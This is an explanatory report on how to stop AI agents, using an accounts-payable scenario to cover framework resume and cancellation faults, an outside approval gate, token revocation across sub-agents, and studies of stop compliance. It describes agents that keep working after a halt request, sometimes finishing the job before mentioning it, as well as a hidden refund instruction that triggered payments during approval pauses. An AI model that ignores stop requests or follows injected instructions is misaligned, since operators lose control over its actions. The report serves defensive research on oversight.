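The simplest precaution is to ask for approval before sending the payment. If the payment must come first, developers can put it in a task. LangChain's *durable execution* recommends this for outside actions because the framework retrieves a task's saved result on resume. Developers can also split the step in two, with the payment first and the approval second. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a LangGraph user complains that splitting the step feels like unnecessary ceremony and asks for a supported way to tell whether a step is resuming.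 The user had found an internal marker that seemed to show this, but it also switched on during ordinary retries.

LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI's frameworks passed the resume test because they keep completed work when a run pauses, but passing doesn't rule out every duplicate action. LlamaIndex's *durable workflows* says that completed steps don't run again, but that a step in progress when the program saved its state restarts from the beginning. If the payments sub-agent has sent the money but not finished the step, a restart could send it again. The documentation tells developers to make such steps safe to repeat.

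No framework can remove this gap by itself. Lecture slides from UT Austin explain why with the example of a program that creates a change request on a code-hosting service. The program can't record the request and create it on the outside service at the same instant. If it records its intention first, a crash can leave a record of a request that was never created, and if it creates the request first, a crash can leave a request with no record. The solution in the slides is to give each action a stable identity, such as the invoice number in a payment reference, and to look for that identity in the outside system before acting again.

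Crashes can also expose errors in how the framework saves its state. The researcher reported that, in LangGraph's "sync" setting, a crash at the same moment led to a correct recovery on one machine and a duplicate action on another. Several other developers reproduced the duplicate, and maintainers or community members proposed three fixes. Outsiders have checked this finding more than the rest of the preprint.

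### A payment that lands after the stop

A tool call can still take effect after its agent is cancelled if the tool runs on a background thread, a separate line of work inside the same program. Suppose the payments sub-agent has called a slow payment service on such a thread when an employee presses cancel. The framework marks the run as cancelled and notifies the employee, but the thread keeps running and the payment goes out a few seconds later.

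Whether cancelling stops an action already under way depends on technical details that the person pressing the button can't see. In the Python frameworks where the researcher tried both kinds of tool, an asynchronous tool stopped cleanly, but the same tool running on a background thread didn't. In LangGraph.js, even the asynchronous version completed its action after the cancellation, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt a promise, its standard unit of pending work. Two agents with the same cancel button could behave differently because a developer chose another library for the payment tool.

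A timeout can do more damage than a cancellation because software often retries after a timeout. If the framework gives up on a payment after 30 seconds and the payment goes through at 35, a retry at 31 seconds may pay the supplier twice. CrewAI instead kept the caller waiting past the deadline until the action had finished, and only then reported the timeout. This avoids telling the caller that the work has ended while it is still running, but reporting a failure after a successful payment also invites a retry.

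Moving to a different kind of software solves only part of the problem. The researcher ran the same tests on Temporal, which records each step of a workflow so that it can recover after a crash. Temporal didn't repeat a completed action on recovery, but other actions still happened during an approval wait. A task that regularly reported its progress received the cancellation and stopped, while one that didn't report finished its action after the caller had seen the cancellation. This is a documented limit that developers need to plan around, since Temporal's documentation states that tasks have to cooperate with cancellation.

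Some frameworks make the developer choose when a cancelled agent stops. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes modes that stop the agent immediately, after the current model call, or after all current tool calls. If the agent doesn't reach a safe stopping point in time, the framework cancels it immediately. For the accounts-payable agent, waiting for tool calls to finish makes it easier to tell the state of each payment, but it also lets a fraudulent payment finish unless the operator has already closed the payment gateway.

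Evidence from another developer suggests that a complete stop is hard to build even for someone who is trying to build one. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) lists 30 design decisions for an agent framework and checks them against Crewroom, Joshi's own desktop framework. Crewroom passed a test of the basic rule that no new tool call or model request starts after a stop, but it failed the full checklist item on stopping, which has several parts. Overall, Crewroom met 11 of the 30 items, failed 14 and wasn't tested on five. Joshi was the only assessor, but developers have little reason to exaggerate the faults of their own products.

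### How often live models trigger the problem

The small test programs show what a framework permits, but not how often a real agent would encounter it. That depends on the model requesting several actions in one step. The preprint measures this in several ways, with results ranging from zero to 100%.

The first measurement used ten invented tasks, each with one consequential tool and two harmless lookups. The researcher ran each task 100 times per model and counted how often the model requested the consequential action and a lookup together. GPT-4o did so in 14% of all runs, and in 75 of 100 runs of one clean-up task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4% of runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 2%, with all of Gemini's cases on an invoice task.

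These percentages measure opportunities for failure. Nobody loses money if a purchase-order lookup goes ahead while a payment waits for approval, but it is dangerous if the consequential action goes ahead.

The researcher then connected live models to LangGraph and let the actions run, with the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another. Across four models and 1,200 runs, the action happened during the pause 215 times.

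| Model | Runs | Actions during the approval pause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 300 | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 300 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 300 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 300 | 0 |

That is 18% of runs, more than the 14% in the earlier measurement, because the researcher used only the three tasks most likely to cause trouble. Whenever a model requested the actions together, the consequential one went ahead. The rate also depends on where the approval is placed. In the random workflows, LangGraph held every risky action that had an approval directly before it, so a company that places approvals there should not expect 18%.

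The results were much less worrying on tasks that the researcher hadn't written. In 431 turns of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, GPT-4o and Claude made 71 sets of requests that included a consequential action, and none also contained a harmless lookup. The models usually gathered information first and then acted, one action at a time. But GPT-4o put two or more consequential actions together in nine of its 52 sets, which is more dangerous than combining an action with a lookup, while Claude never did this.

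In five tasks that each called for two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying colleagues, GPT-4o requested both actions together in all 500 runs. Paying a supplier and sending a remittance email is a similar job. Such jobs are not rare even in τ-bench, where 60 of the 165 reference solutions the researcher examined need at least two consequential actions.

An attacker can also create the conditions deliberately. The researcher hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer-support ticket and ran each of four models 100 times. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in seven and Gemini in none. In all 121 cases, the refund went out during the approval pause.

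An operator can't use any one of these rates as a forecast. Newer models may combine actions more or less often than these, and the type of work seems to matter at least as much as the model. An agent that pays one invoice at a time may run for months without a problem, then have one at the end of a month when someone asks it to pay 50 invoices together.

### What public bug reports add

The researcher also found 13 incidents, dated March 2025 to May 2026, in the public issue trackers for LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex in which a framework's controls had failed. Five concern parallel approvals, six concern repeated work on resume and two concern cancellation. In one of the cancellation reports, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after being cancelled or timing out.

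None of the 13 reports describes a consequential action that went ahead while a person was deciding whether to approve another. The five reports about parallel approvals show faults in how the framework handles the requests, which is weaker evidence. Operators may have missed such actions or blamed the tool, as the researcher suggests, but such actions may also be rare.

The reports show that people outside the laboratory have encountered the resume and cancellation problems. Their count can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many runs happened without a report. LangGraph's faults are also easier to find than those of a private product, because its large tracker is public.

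### Checking every action at an outside gate

The preprint's proposed repair is SoundGate, a small program that runs outside the agent framework. Before a tool does anything consequential, it has to ask SoundGate for permission. The request identifies the run and the action, and SoundGate checks it in a fixed order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this action in this run, it refuses the duplicate.
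3. If someone has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the request until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

In the underlying framework, a cancelled thread may still keep running and a resumed step may still start again, but SoundGate blocks any payment either one attempts. When the researcher repeated the 1,200 live runs with every consequential action passing through SoundGate, none of those actions happened during the pause. The same was true of the 400 runs with the hidden refund instruction.

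A gate that refused everything would get the same result, so the researcher also checked that SoundGate let legitimate actions through. In 20 τ-bench retail episodes, it released all 20 consequential actions, taking a median of 1.1 milliseconds to check each one. The episodes lasted about 37 seconds with or without it. Every action in this test was approved immediately, so these times don't include how long a manager would take to decide. In a separate test, saving each decision to disk so that it survives a crash raised the typical delay to between 7 and 11 milliseconds, which is still negligible for a supplier payment.

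The results hold only if every consequential action goes through the gate. Connecting one tool takes about 22 lines of Python, but a company first has to find all the tools that need connecting. If a developer adds a second payment tool and forgets to connect it, payments from that tool go out unchecked.

The operating system can catch this mistake. The researcher used Linux network controls to let the tools reach only SoundGate, so a forgotten tool failed with an error the first time it tried to contact anything else. Network controls can't stop actions that need no network request from the agent, such as writing payment files to a shared folder that the finance system collects and pays overnight. The company would also have to restrict where the agent can write files, which the researcher tested separately.

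Detecting duplicates also depends on the identity attached to each action. If the payments sub-agent uses the invoice number, SoundGate detects a repeated payment when the run resumes. If the sub-agent creates a random number for each attempt, SoundGate treats every repeat as new and releases the duplicate. If the sub-agent uses only the supplier's name, SoundGate wrongly blocks the second of two genuine invoices in the same run. SoundGate looks for duplicates only within a run, and would release a second payment if the same invoice came back in next week's run, so the payment system still needs its own check for duplicate invoices.

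SoundGate blocks a cancelled run's late actions only if it has received the cancellation, so the operator's stop command has to reach both SoundGate and the framework. If the main agent and the payments sub-agent have separate run identities, the command has to cover both. SoundGate also can't recall a payment it has already released, so it complements withdrawal of the agent's credentials rather than replacing it.

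If SoundGate is unavailable, the connected tools do not act. When the researcher killed the program mid-run and restarted it, it still blocked a repeat of an action it had released before the crash. Mathematical checks of its decision rules and randomised testing found two errors, one of which could have released the same action twice. The researcher corrected both. This is more scrutiny than most vendors publish for a kill switch, but all of it comes from the person who wrote the software.

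A company could build SoundGate's checks into its own payment gateway, which already sits outside the agent, without adopting SoundGate itself. The gateway would also have to record which payments it has released, which ones a person has refused and which runs someone has stopped, because blocking the agent's traffic alone would not prevent duplicates or enforce a rejection.

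## Revoking credentials and ending delegated work

A company's own gateway can refuse payments from a stopped agent, but the agent may also use services that the company doesn't run, such as a bank's interface or a supplier's ordering portal. For those services, the company has to revoke the agent's credentials and rely on each service to refuse the next request. A service may keep accepting a revoked credential for an hour, and revoking the main agent's credentials may not stop its sub-agents, queued jobs or next scheduled run.

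### How an agent gets and uses an access token

Many business services use OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access to an account. When the payments sub-agent starts, its framework proves the agent's identity to an authorization server in the company's identity service. The server returns an access token, which records whose token it is, what the holder may do and when the token expires. The framework attaches the token to every request, and the payment system checks it before acting. When the token expires, the framework gets another, often by presenting a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used only to get access tokens.

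The payment system can check whether a token is still valid by querying the authorization server. If the server signed the token, the payment system can instead check it locally by verifying the signature and reading the expiry time and permissions. A local check is fast, but it can't detect revocation because revoking a token doesn't change its contents. If the server issues a one-hour token at 9:00 and the operator revokes it at 9:01, a payment system that only checks locally will accept it until 10:00.

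*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) specifies that a revocation request invalidates the token it names and, where applicable, other tokens from the same grant (the original permission). In a draft of that standard, Lodderstedt warns of a delay during which the invalidation has reached some servers but not others. He also recommends that revoking a refresh token end the access tokens from the same grant, if the server can revoke access tokens. An operator who revokes only the current access token may achieve little, because the agent's framework can use the refresh token to get a new one.

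### How many calls get through

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates the worst case by multiplying the agent's call rate by how long a service can act on outdated information. With local checks, that time is the token's lifetime. At 20 calls a minute, the accounts-payable agents could make the 1,200 further calls mentioned earlier with 60-minute tokens, or 100 with 5-minute tokens.

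These are maximums, which apply if the operator revokes the tokens just after the server issues them. If the operator revokes them at a random moment, half the lifetime remains on average, which leaves time for 600 or 50 calls.

| How the service learns of a revocation | Further calls at 20 a minute | Delay in normal work | If the identity service is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token expires | Up to 1,200 | One renewal an hour per agent | Agents work until their tokens expire |
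| 5-minute token expires | Up to 100 | One renewal every five minutes per agent | All agents stop within five minutes |
| Pushed notice arrives after six seconds | Up to 2 | None per call | No notice arrives, so revoked tokens work until they expire |
| Service asks on every call | Only requests it has already accepted | A network round trip per call | The service refuses every call or accepts calls it can't check |

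Shorter token lifetimes reduce how long a revoked agent can keep working, and they add little traffic. Going from 60 minutes to five raises the number of renewals for the three agents from 72 to 864 a day, which any identity service can handle. The bigger drawback is that the agents depend more on that service. If it fails for 20 minutes, an agent with a 60-minute token has a two in three chance of working through the outage, while an agent with a 5-minute token will stop.

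Checking every call gives the tightest control. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) consider the added delay acceptable in most cases. They are surely right about supplier payments, where nobody minds waiting a fraction of a second longer. But the checks burden large systems more. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) modelled 1,000 gateways and blocked the operator's connection to a fifth of them. Checking every request took about 100 times as many messages as having each gateway regularly read a log of revocations. If the gateways refused whatever they couldn't check, availability fell by 20%.

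### Pushed notices and the Shared Signals Framework

The identity service can instead notify other services of a revocation as soon as it happens. The Shared Signals Framework, a protocol from the OpenID Foundation, does this with signed notices of security events, such as the end of a session. The identity service either pushes each notice to a receiver or holds it until the receiver requests it (polling). *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the same foundation, describes the result as near-real-time revocation.

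Liu and colleagues tested both routes, push and polling, with Keycloak, an open-source identity server. After a successful push, two gateways refused all 225 test calls. In the polling test, one gateway kept allowing calls until its receiver checked for new notices, and then refused all 225. At 20 calls a minute, a receiver that polls every 30 seconds could let through up to 10 calls, plus any that arrive while the notice is being delivered.

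Polling doesn't always make up for a failed push. Once a receiver acknowledges a pushed notice, Keycloak marks it as delivered, so a later poll won't return it even if the receiver failed to pass it to its gateways. A company should combine pushed notices with short token lifetimes. With 5-minute tokens and a notice that takes six seconds to arrive, about two calls get through if the notice works and up to 100 if it is lost.

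### Limiting the number of uses

South and Parakhin both recommend tokens that work only a set number of times. With a limit of 50 calls, for example, the agent then has to request a new token from the authorization server, which denies the request if someone has revoked the agent's access. After revocation, the agent can make at most 50 more calls with its current token, however fast it works.

Parakhin, who works at Okta, simulated an agent making 100 calls in each time step. After revocation, the agent made 6,000 unauthorised calls with a token lasting 60 steps, 2,400 with checks every 23 steps, 500 with a revocation notice that took five steps to arrive, and 50 with a 50-use limit. All four results match his formulas exactly, as expected in a simulation with fixed speeds and delays. They confirm the arithmetic but don't show how a real identity service would perform under load.

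Use limits help less with slow agents. In another of Parakhin's simulations, a chain of banking agents worked slowly and their tokens had only 20 steps left at revocation. With a 60-use limit, the agents made 32 unauthorised calls on average, compared with 30 when the tokens simply expired. A payments sub-agent that pays ten invoices a day could keep a 50-use token for five days, so the token needs an expiry time as well.

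The limit also applies to each token separately. If each of the three accounts-payable agents holds a new 50-use token, they can make 150 calls between them. The limit doesn't restrict the size of each payment, so an attacker who expects to lose access can use the remaining calls for the largest payments. A company should also cap the total amount paid. The method adds modest overhead. Parakhin estimates that with a 50-use token, one call in 50 needs a renewal, and with a 10-use token, one in ten does.

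### What survives when the main agent stops

Suppose the operator ends the main agent's loop at 10:00 and revokes its tokens. The agent has already passed work to both sub-agents, queued a batch of payments for 10:30 and left its usual schedule in place.

| Still active at 10:01 | Why it survives | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Records sub-agent | It runs its own loop with its own token | Ending its loop and revoking its token |
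| Payments sub-agent | It has its own token and also works for an expenses agent | Withdrawing only the authority it received from the main agent |
| Payment batch due at 10:30 | The queue has accepted it, and another program will send it | Deleting the batch, or refusing it at the payment system |
| Restart at 6:00 the next day | The scheduler starts a new run, which requests new tokens | Disabling the schedule and the agent's registration |

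*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes sub-agents that keep running after their supervisor has gone, and attributes this to a gap in how the company manages agents' identities. It recommends passing the stop signal to every sub-agent and checking authority again at each privileged action. A check at the start of a task isn't enough, because the operator may withdraw authority halfway through.

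Whether one revocation can reach a sub-agent depends on how the sub-agent got its token. With OAuth Token Exchange, the main agent asks the authorization server for a narrower token for the sub-agent. The server takes part in each delegation, which slows the work slightly but makes revocation simpler. With token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, the main agent can create the narrower token without contacting the server. The company may then have no list of the tokens in circulation, and South calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved". If the company gave the sub-agent an independent credential, revoking the main agent's grant won't affect that credential.

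Subramanian and Sengupta propose that each service trace a token back through the chain of delegation before acting on it. The operator could then revoke the first grant as an emergency stop, and every service would refuse every agent further down the chain. This needs an online check, so the company again has to accept some delay and depend on the service that answers it.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes another option, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials. A sub-agent's credential works only while the sub-agent keeps receiving proof that its parent is running. If each proof lasted 30 seconds, the accounts-payable sub-agents could make up to 10 calls after the main agent stopped. However, a crash of the main agent also halts legitimate payments. If an attacker controls the main agent, the scheme doesn't help until someone stops that agent.

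The payments sub-agent is harder to handle because it serves two agents. Revoking all its authority would hold up staff expenses, but leaving it alone would let it finish the main agent's invoices. *VERA* (2026) handles this case by revoking a single link in the network of delegations. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains that a shared agent keeps its access while at least one independent chain of authority remains valid. In accounts payable, this requires each payment request to show which agent made it. Otherwise the sub-agent could send a supplier's payment under the authority it holds for expenses.

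The queued batch may not use the agents' tokens. A separate program takes jobs from the queue and sends them to the payment system with its own credential, which the operator has had no reason to revoke. If each job identifies the original grant, the payment system can refuse the job. If not, someone has to find the batch and delete it before 10:30.

South distinguishes revoking an agent's tokens from de-provisioning, which permanently removes the agent's identity and permissions. An agent that has only lost its tokens may still be registered with the authorization server, in which case the server will issue it new ones at the scheduled 6:00 restart. If the company expects to repair the agent and use it again, disabling the registration is enough, as long as the agent can't re-enable it.

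### Whether a revocation has been enforced

After a revocation, an administrator may see a success message, which could refer to any of the six stages that Liu and colleagues define (C0 to C5).

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The identity service has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | It has queued a signed notice |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored it |
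| C4 | Every gateway on a fixed list has started refusing the agent and returned a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden effect has come through those gateways during a set period |

The receiver has the revocation at C3, but the gateways enforce it only at C4. Liu and colleagues count a revocation as complete when C0, C4 and C5 all hold. They prove that nobody can judge completion from C0 to C3 alone, because these can look the same whether every gateway refuses the agent or one gateway never receives the revocation and lets a call through.

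They then produced the second situation on 16 cloud machines, with two receivers that each had four gateways behind them. In every round, the researchers revoked an agent's session and sent 225 calls, each meant to create a file or a database record. With all connections working, the gateways refused every call. When the researchers blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways, that receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation notice, but 112 of the 225 calls went through and took effect. This happened in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a second set of machines. After they restored the connection, no calls got through.

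The 112 calls, just under half, were the ones the researchers had assigned to the disconnected gateways. The figure does not measure how often such a fault occurs in companies, but the experiment shows that an operator could receive a truthful delivery report while half of the gateways still let the agent act.

Liu and colleagues also let a live agent choose its own calls on ten tasks, using the small and now dated model GPT-4.1 mini. When the revocation reached the gateway, the agent made 31 further calls, and the gateway refused them all. When the revocation didn't reach the gateway, the agent made 344 further calls, which caused 145 effects. The agent completed few of its tasks in either case, but this matters little here because a gateway with outdated information would also let a better agent's calls through.

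The researchers compared three rules for declaring a revocation complete, using eight test cases. The revocation was actually complete in only one of them. A rule that treated a revocation as complete once the receiver had stored it wrongly passed all seven of the others. A rule that required receipts from all the gateways wrongly passed five, for example where an effect had already occurred. The rule that required the full set of stages wrongly passed none. The researchers wrote the test cases themselves, so the counts illustrate the weaknesses of the simpler rules but don't measure error rates in practice.

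Standards are only beginning to distinguish a successful revocation request from a completed revocation. The IETF's *Global Token Revocation* (2026), a draft internet standard, makes this distinction. But as Liu and colleagues point out, completion in the draft concerns tokens at the identity service and doesn't require receipts from gateways.

### Whether all work under a grant has ended

Work can remain outstanding even when the listed gateways enforce a revocation. Suppose the company watches its gateways for an hour after a revocation and sees no forbidden effect, which satisfies C5. A payment queued for the next day could still go out with another program's credential.

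Zhu and Wang (2026) define a stricter condition, root-scoped quiescence, in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. The root is the original authority behind a piece of work, such as the finance director's permission for the agents to pay invoices. The condition holds when nothing under the withdrawn permission can cause a new effect and the company has accounted for everything that services accepted under that permission before they began refusing it. Work under other permissions may continue.

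In the accounts-payable company, the procedure would run roughly as follows:

1. A central record marks the invoice permission as retired, so nobody can issue or pass on new authority under it.
2. The payment system, supplier database and mail server each install a fence, a rule that refuses any further action under the retired permission.
3. Each system reports the work it accepted before its fence and confirms that this work can't lead to anything more.
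4. A coordinator matches every message that one system sent to another with a record that the other accepted it, refused it or let it expire.
5. A separate program checks the evidence and issues a certificate if nothing is missing.

The fourth step covers jobs in transit, which individual reports can't reveal. If the main agent has just sent a payment job and the queue hasn't yet received it, both can accurately report that they have nothing outstanding.

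The expenses agent's work can continue through the shared payments sub-agent because that work uses a different permission. A payment that began under the invoice permission can continue only if another current permission is sufficient by itself and the system formally records the switch, which takes more than changing a label on the payment.

The checking program can return "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". A known live job gives "not quiescent", and missing evidence normally gives "indeterminate". The program never changes either result to "quiescent" just because time has passed. This is a sensible rule for companies to copy, since an employee who has heard nothing from the bank for an hour still doesn't know whether the bank will act.

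Zhu and Wang prove that the procedure never issues a false certificate under their assumptions, which are demanding. The company has to know every route by which the agents' work could cause an effect, and every system on those routes has to enforce a fence and report accurately. If a system can neither list its outstanding work nor install a fence, the only sound result is "indeterminate". The accounts-payable company would get this result if its bank offered neither function.

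They also tested a small implementation in 17 local cases, all of which gave the expected results. In the two cases that relied on cancellation alone, an already scheduled action took effect after the worker program had acknowledged the cancellation. The action also took effect in a case where they retired the permission without a fence. In the two cases with both measures, the fence blocked the action, and it still did so after a restart. A separately written checker rejected 44 records they had deliberately falsified.

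The tests involved no real bank, identity service or cloud provider. They also didn't measure token revocation, and Zhu and Wang use argument alone to show that it is insufficient. Still, the comparison shows that revoking permission centrally doesn't stop work already on its way, so the payment system also has to refuse the payment.

A company can apply much of this without the formal certificate. Its incident log can record when the identity service accepted the revocation, when each gateway confirmed enforcement, and when staff cleared the last queue and schedule. If those times are 10:00, 10:01 and 10:25, the operator should report at 10:01 that the listed gateways are refusing the agent, and wait until 10:25 to report that its work has ended.

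### Payments already submitted

A token gives an agent permission to submit a payment. Once the payment system has accepted the instruction, it may not need the token again, so revoking the token may not stop the payment. Zhu and Wang's procedure accounts for such payments but doesn't undo them. The service that now holds the payment has to cancel or reverse it separately.

If a payment is still waiting in the company's payment system, an employee may be able to cancel it there. If the bank has accepted it, the company has to ask the bank to cancel it or, once the money has moved, to try to recover it. Success depends on the type of payment and how far it has progressed. A bank may acknowledge a cancellation request while the payment is completing, so staff should wait for the payment's final status before they record it as stopped.

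If the operator stopped the agent before the payment system replied, staff should look up the invoice number in that system before resending the payment, as they would after a timeout.

The responders' emergency login should also let them look up and cancel payments by a separate route, because the operator may have closed the gateway that cancellation requests normally pass through.

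## Whether models obey an instruction to stop

Closing a gateway or revoking a token works regardless of what the model produces next. An employee in a hurry may instead type "stop paying invoices" into the agent's chat window. The message becomes part of the prompt, and the model may still respond with another tool call.

That employee's instruction is a requested stop, which works only if the model complies. An enforced stop takes effect outside the model, for instance in the framework or at a gateway. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. A request can also fail to reach part of the system. The payments sub-agent has its own prompt, so it won't see a message that an employee sends only to the main agent.

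### Asking an agent to stay out

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, June 2026) measures how often agents comply with a notice called the Recuse Signal. A server sends the notice through a channel that the agent already reads, such as the banner shown at login over SSH, a standard way to control a remote machine. The notice has one line in a fixed format, which software can recognise, and a short explanation in plain language. "Deny" is a request to leave, "throttle" to slow down, "warn" to take note and carry on, and "halt" to stop work that the agent has already begun.

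The signal resembles robots.txt, the file website owners use to ask crawlers to stay out. An agent with valid credentials can ignore the signal, and Munirathinam states that it is not a security control.

In the first tests, agents had to report how much disk space was free on a server. Their credentials worked, so the notice was the only obstacle. Munirathinam tested the "deny" notice 20 times on each of five models.

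| Model | Refused to start |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 of the 3 trials in which it engaged with the notice |

Refusal rates ranged from 55% to 100% among the four models that reliably received and engaged with the notice. Llama mostly produced malformed output and never connected, so its result is weak evidence about whether it would obey. Without the notice, the agents completed the task in 98 of 100 trials, which is good evidence that the notice caused the refusals.

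The milder notices had almost no effect. No agent withdrew when it saw "throttle" or "warn", which is correct, but "throttle" didn't measurably reduce the number of commands. In 100 trials of "warn", no agent mentioned the warning to its operator, so a company probably won't learn from its agent that a supplier's server has posted a warning about automated access.

A competing instruction can also override a refusal. In a smaller test, Munirathinam told the agents that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o then went ahead in four of five trials, while GPT-4o-mini refused all five times and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, refused both times. GPT-4o may have made the better choice if the authorisation was genuine, but an attacker could make the same claim, and the agent would have only the text to judge it by.

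### Asking a running agent to stop

Munirathinam tested the "halt" notice on a longer job, in which agents had to check a server's disk, memory, load and busiest processes and then write a summary. The notice arrived after the first or second command, so some of the work always remained. It appeared at the end of a command's output in half of the trials and as a message in the conversation in the other half.

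| Model and channel | Noticed the halt | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, in command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, in the conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, repeat, in command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, in command output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The study's main result is that the two OpenAI models stopped in 0 of 40 combined trials (first two rows). Gemini stopped in 80% of its trials on the same server, so the failure isn't common to all models.

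Munirathinam measured whether agents notice an instruction to stop separately from whether they obey it, because the two failures need different fixes. If an agent overlooks the instruction in command output, the operator can move it to the conversation. After this change, the OpenAI models always noticed the instruction, but they still finished the remaining commands and wrote the summary before mentioning that someone had asked them to stop.

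An agent counted as noticing the halt only if its final message mentioned it, so an agent that read the notice and silently ignored it would look the same as one that overlooked it. The count of stops is more reliable because it depends on whether the agent issued another command.

The agents ran about 2.5 commands after the halt, roughly the rest of the job. Munirathinam acknowledges that they may have been finishing up rather than disregarding the request. That distinction matters on a server check, where every command only reads information, and the scoring may seem harsh there. The scoring fits payments much better, because a sub-agent that finishes a queue of 50 invoices after a stop request has paid 50 suppliers.

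### Enforcing the same stop

Munirathinam then put a small program around the agent's loop. It scanned each tool result for the halt line and, if it found the line, ended the loop before the model's next turn. The test used a simulated task and six models, each with 20 enforced trials and 20 ordinary requests.

The program stopped all 120 runs, and no agent took another action. When the same models only received a request to stop, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs, or 23%. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs, while the other five models stopped in eight of 100. Agents that only received the request took another 195 actions in total. In 60 runs without a halt line, the program never stopped an agent by mistake.

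Munirathinam points out that the perfect score is unsurprising, because a program that ends the loop whenever it sees a certain line will stop every run in which the line appears. The test shows that the program worked with six real models, but not whether an enforced stop would halt a payment on a background thread or a sub-agent outside the wrapped loop.

This design has two weaknesses for accounts payable. It acts only when a tool result arrives, so a payment call in progress would finish first. Like any rule triggered by text, it also lets an outsider halt the main agent by emailing an invoice that contains the line. A company can avoid both weaknesses by sending the stop command directly to the payment gateway and the framework.

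### Results for models from 2026

The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, except Claude Sonnet 5, which Munirathinam used only in the enforcement test. No one appears to have directly repeated the server check on the leading models of 2026, but a larger study comes close.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models responded to a stop request inserted partway through recordings of agents working on software tasks. The study gave each model six wordings of the request, at ten positions, in 50 tasks from each of three collections, for 63,000 tests in total. The agents' instructions identified a trusted operator, and an agent could ask the surrounding program to verify the operator's digital signature before deciding whether to stop.

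With this check available, agents failed to stop in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of tests in the three collections. Failing to stop meant refusing, asking for a delay or continuing with the task. Biyani and colleagues also tried unsigned requests, and requests planted in files and query results. An agent should ignore a planted request, since anyone who can edit a file could have written it.

The results for Terminal-Bench 2, a collection of command-line tasks, show how much the source of a request matters.

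| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check | Stopped by a planted request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

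If a company asked 500 agents to stop, a failure rate of 0.3% would leave one or two running, and a rate of 23% would leave 115. Fable 5 was the most obedient model with the check and among the least without it, so a single obedience figure for a model can be misleading.

In the columns without a check, a model that readily obeys its operator's stop requests also tends to obey those from strangers. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored few genuine requests, but it also stopped for 26 of 32 planted ones. Qwen ignored every planted request, but also almost half of the genuine ones. If a company used a very obedient model for accounts payable and had no way to verify requests, outsiders could easily interrupt payments.

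The signature check probably explains much of the improvement, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because the version with the check also named a trusted operator and reminded the agent that it could verify the request. In the third collection, which came from real developers' sessions, 60.8% of the failures happened even after the program had confirmed the signature. Some of these were more confused than defiant, since in 18.5% of the failures whose stated reasons the researchers classified, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option for a delay.

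The wording mattered too. Without the check, agents on Terminal-Bench failed to stop after 31.1% of messages that said their usage budget was nearly exhausted and ordered them to terminate, but after only 3.1% of messages that said a human overseer had requested an emergency halt. Some agents treated the budget message as a deadline. Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". An operator who has to rely on a request should therefore say plainly that a person has ordered the stop and leave out anything that sounds like a reason to hurry.

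These results are much better than 0 of 40, and newer models probably obey more often, but the size of the improvement is unknown because the tasks, wordings and scoring all differ. Biyani and colleagues scored the response to a single request and blocked any commands the agent proposed, whereas Munirathinam let the agents keep working. Their tests also covered only software work, so a company can't assume the same rates for an agent that pays invoices.

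Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other models judged the transcripts and found the developers' sessions harder to recognise as tests than the benchmark tasks. The failure rate in those sessions was 1.4%, between the two benchmark rates. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison is rough because the software and scoring differed.

An agent can also fail to follow a request to change only part of a job. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) describes tests of six models on web tasks in which the user added, revised or withdrew an instruction midway. Even capable agents often kept working from outdated assumptions. Staff who tell the accounts-payable agent to skip one supplier should therefore also block that supplier in the payment system.

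### Why an agent might accept being stopped

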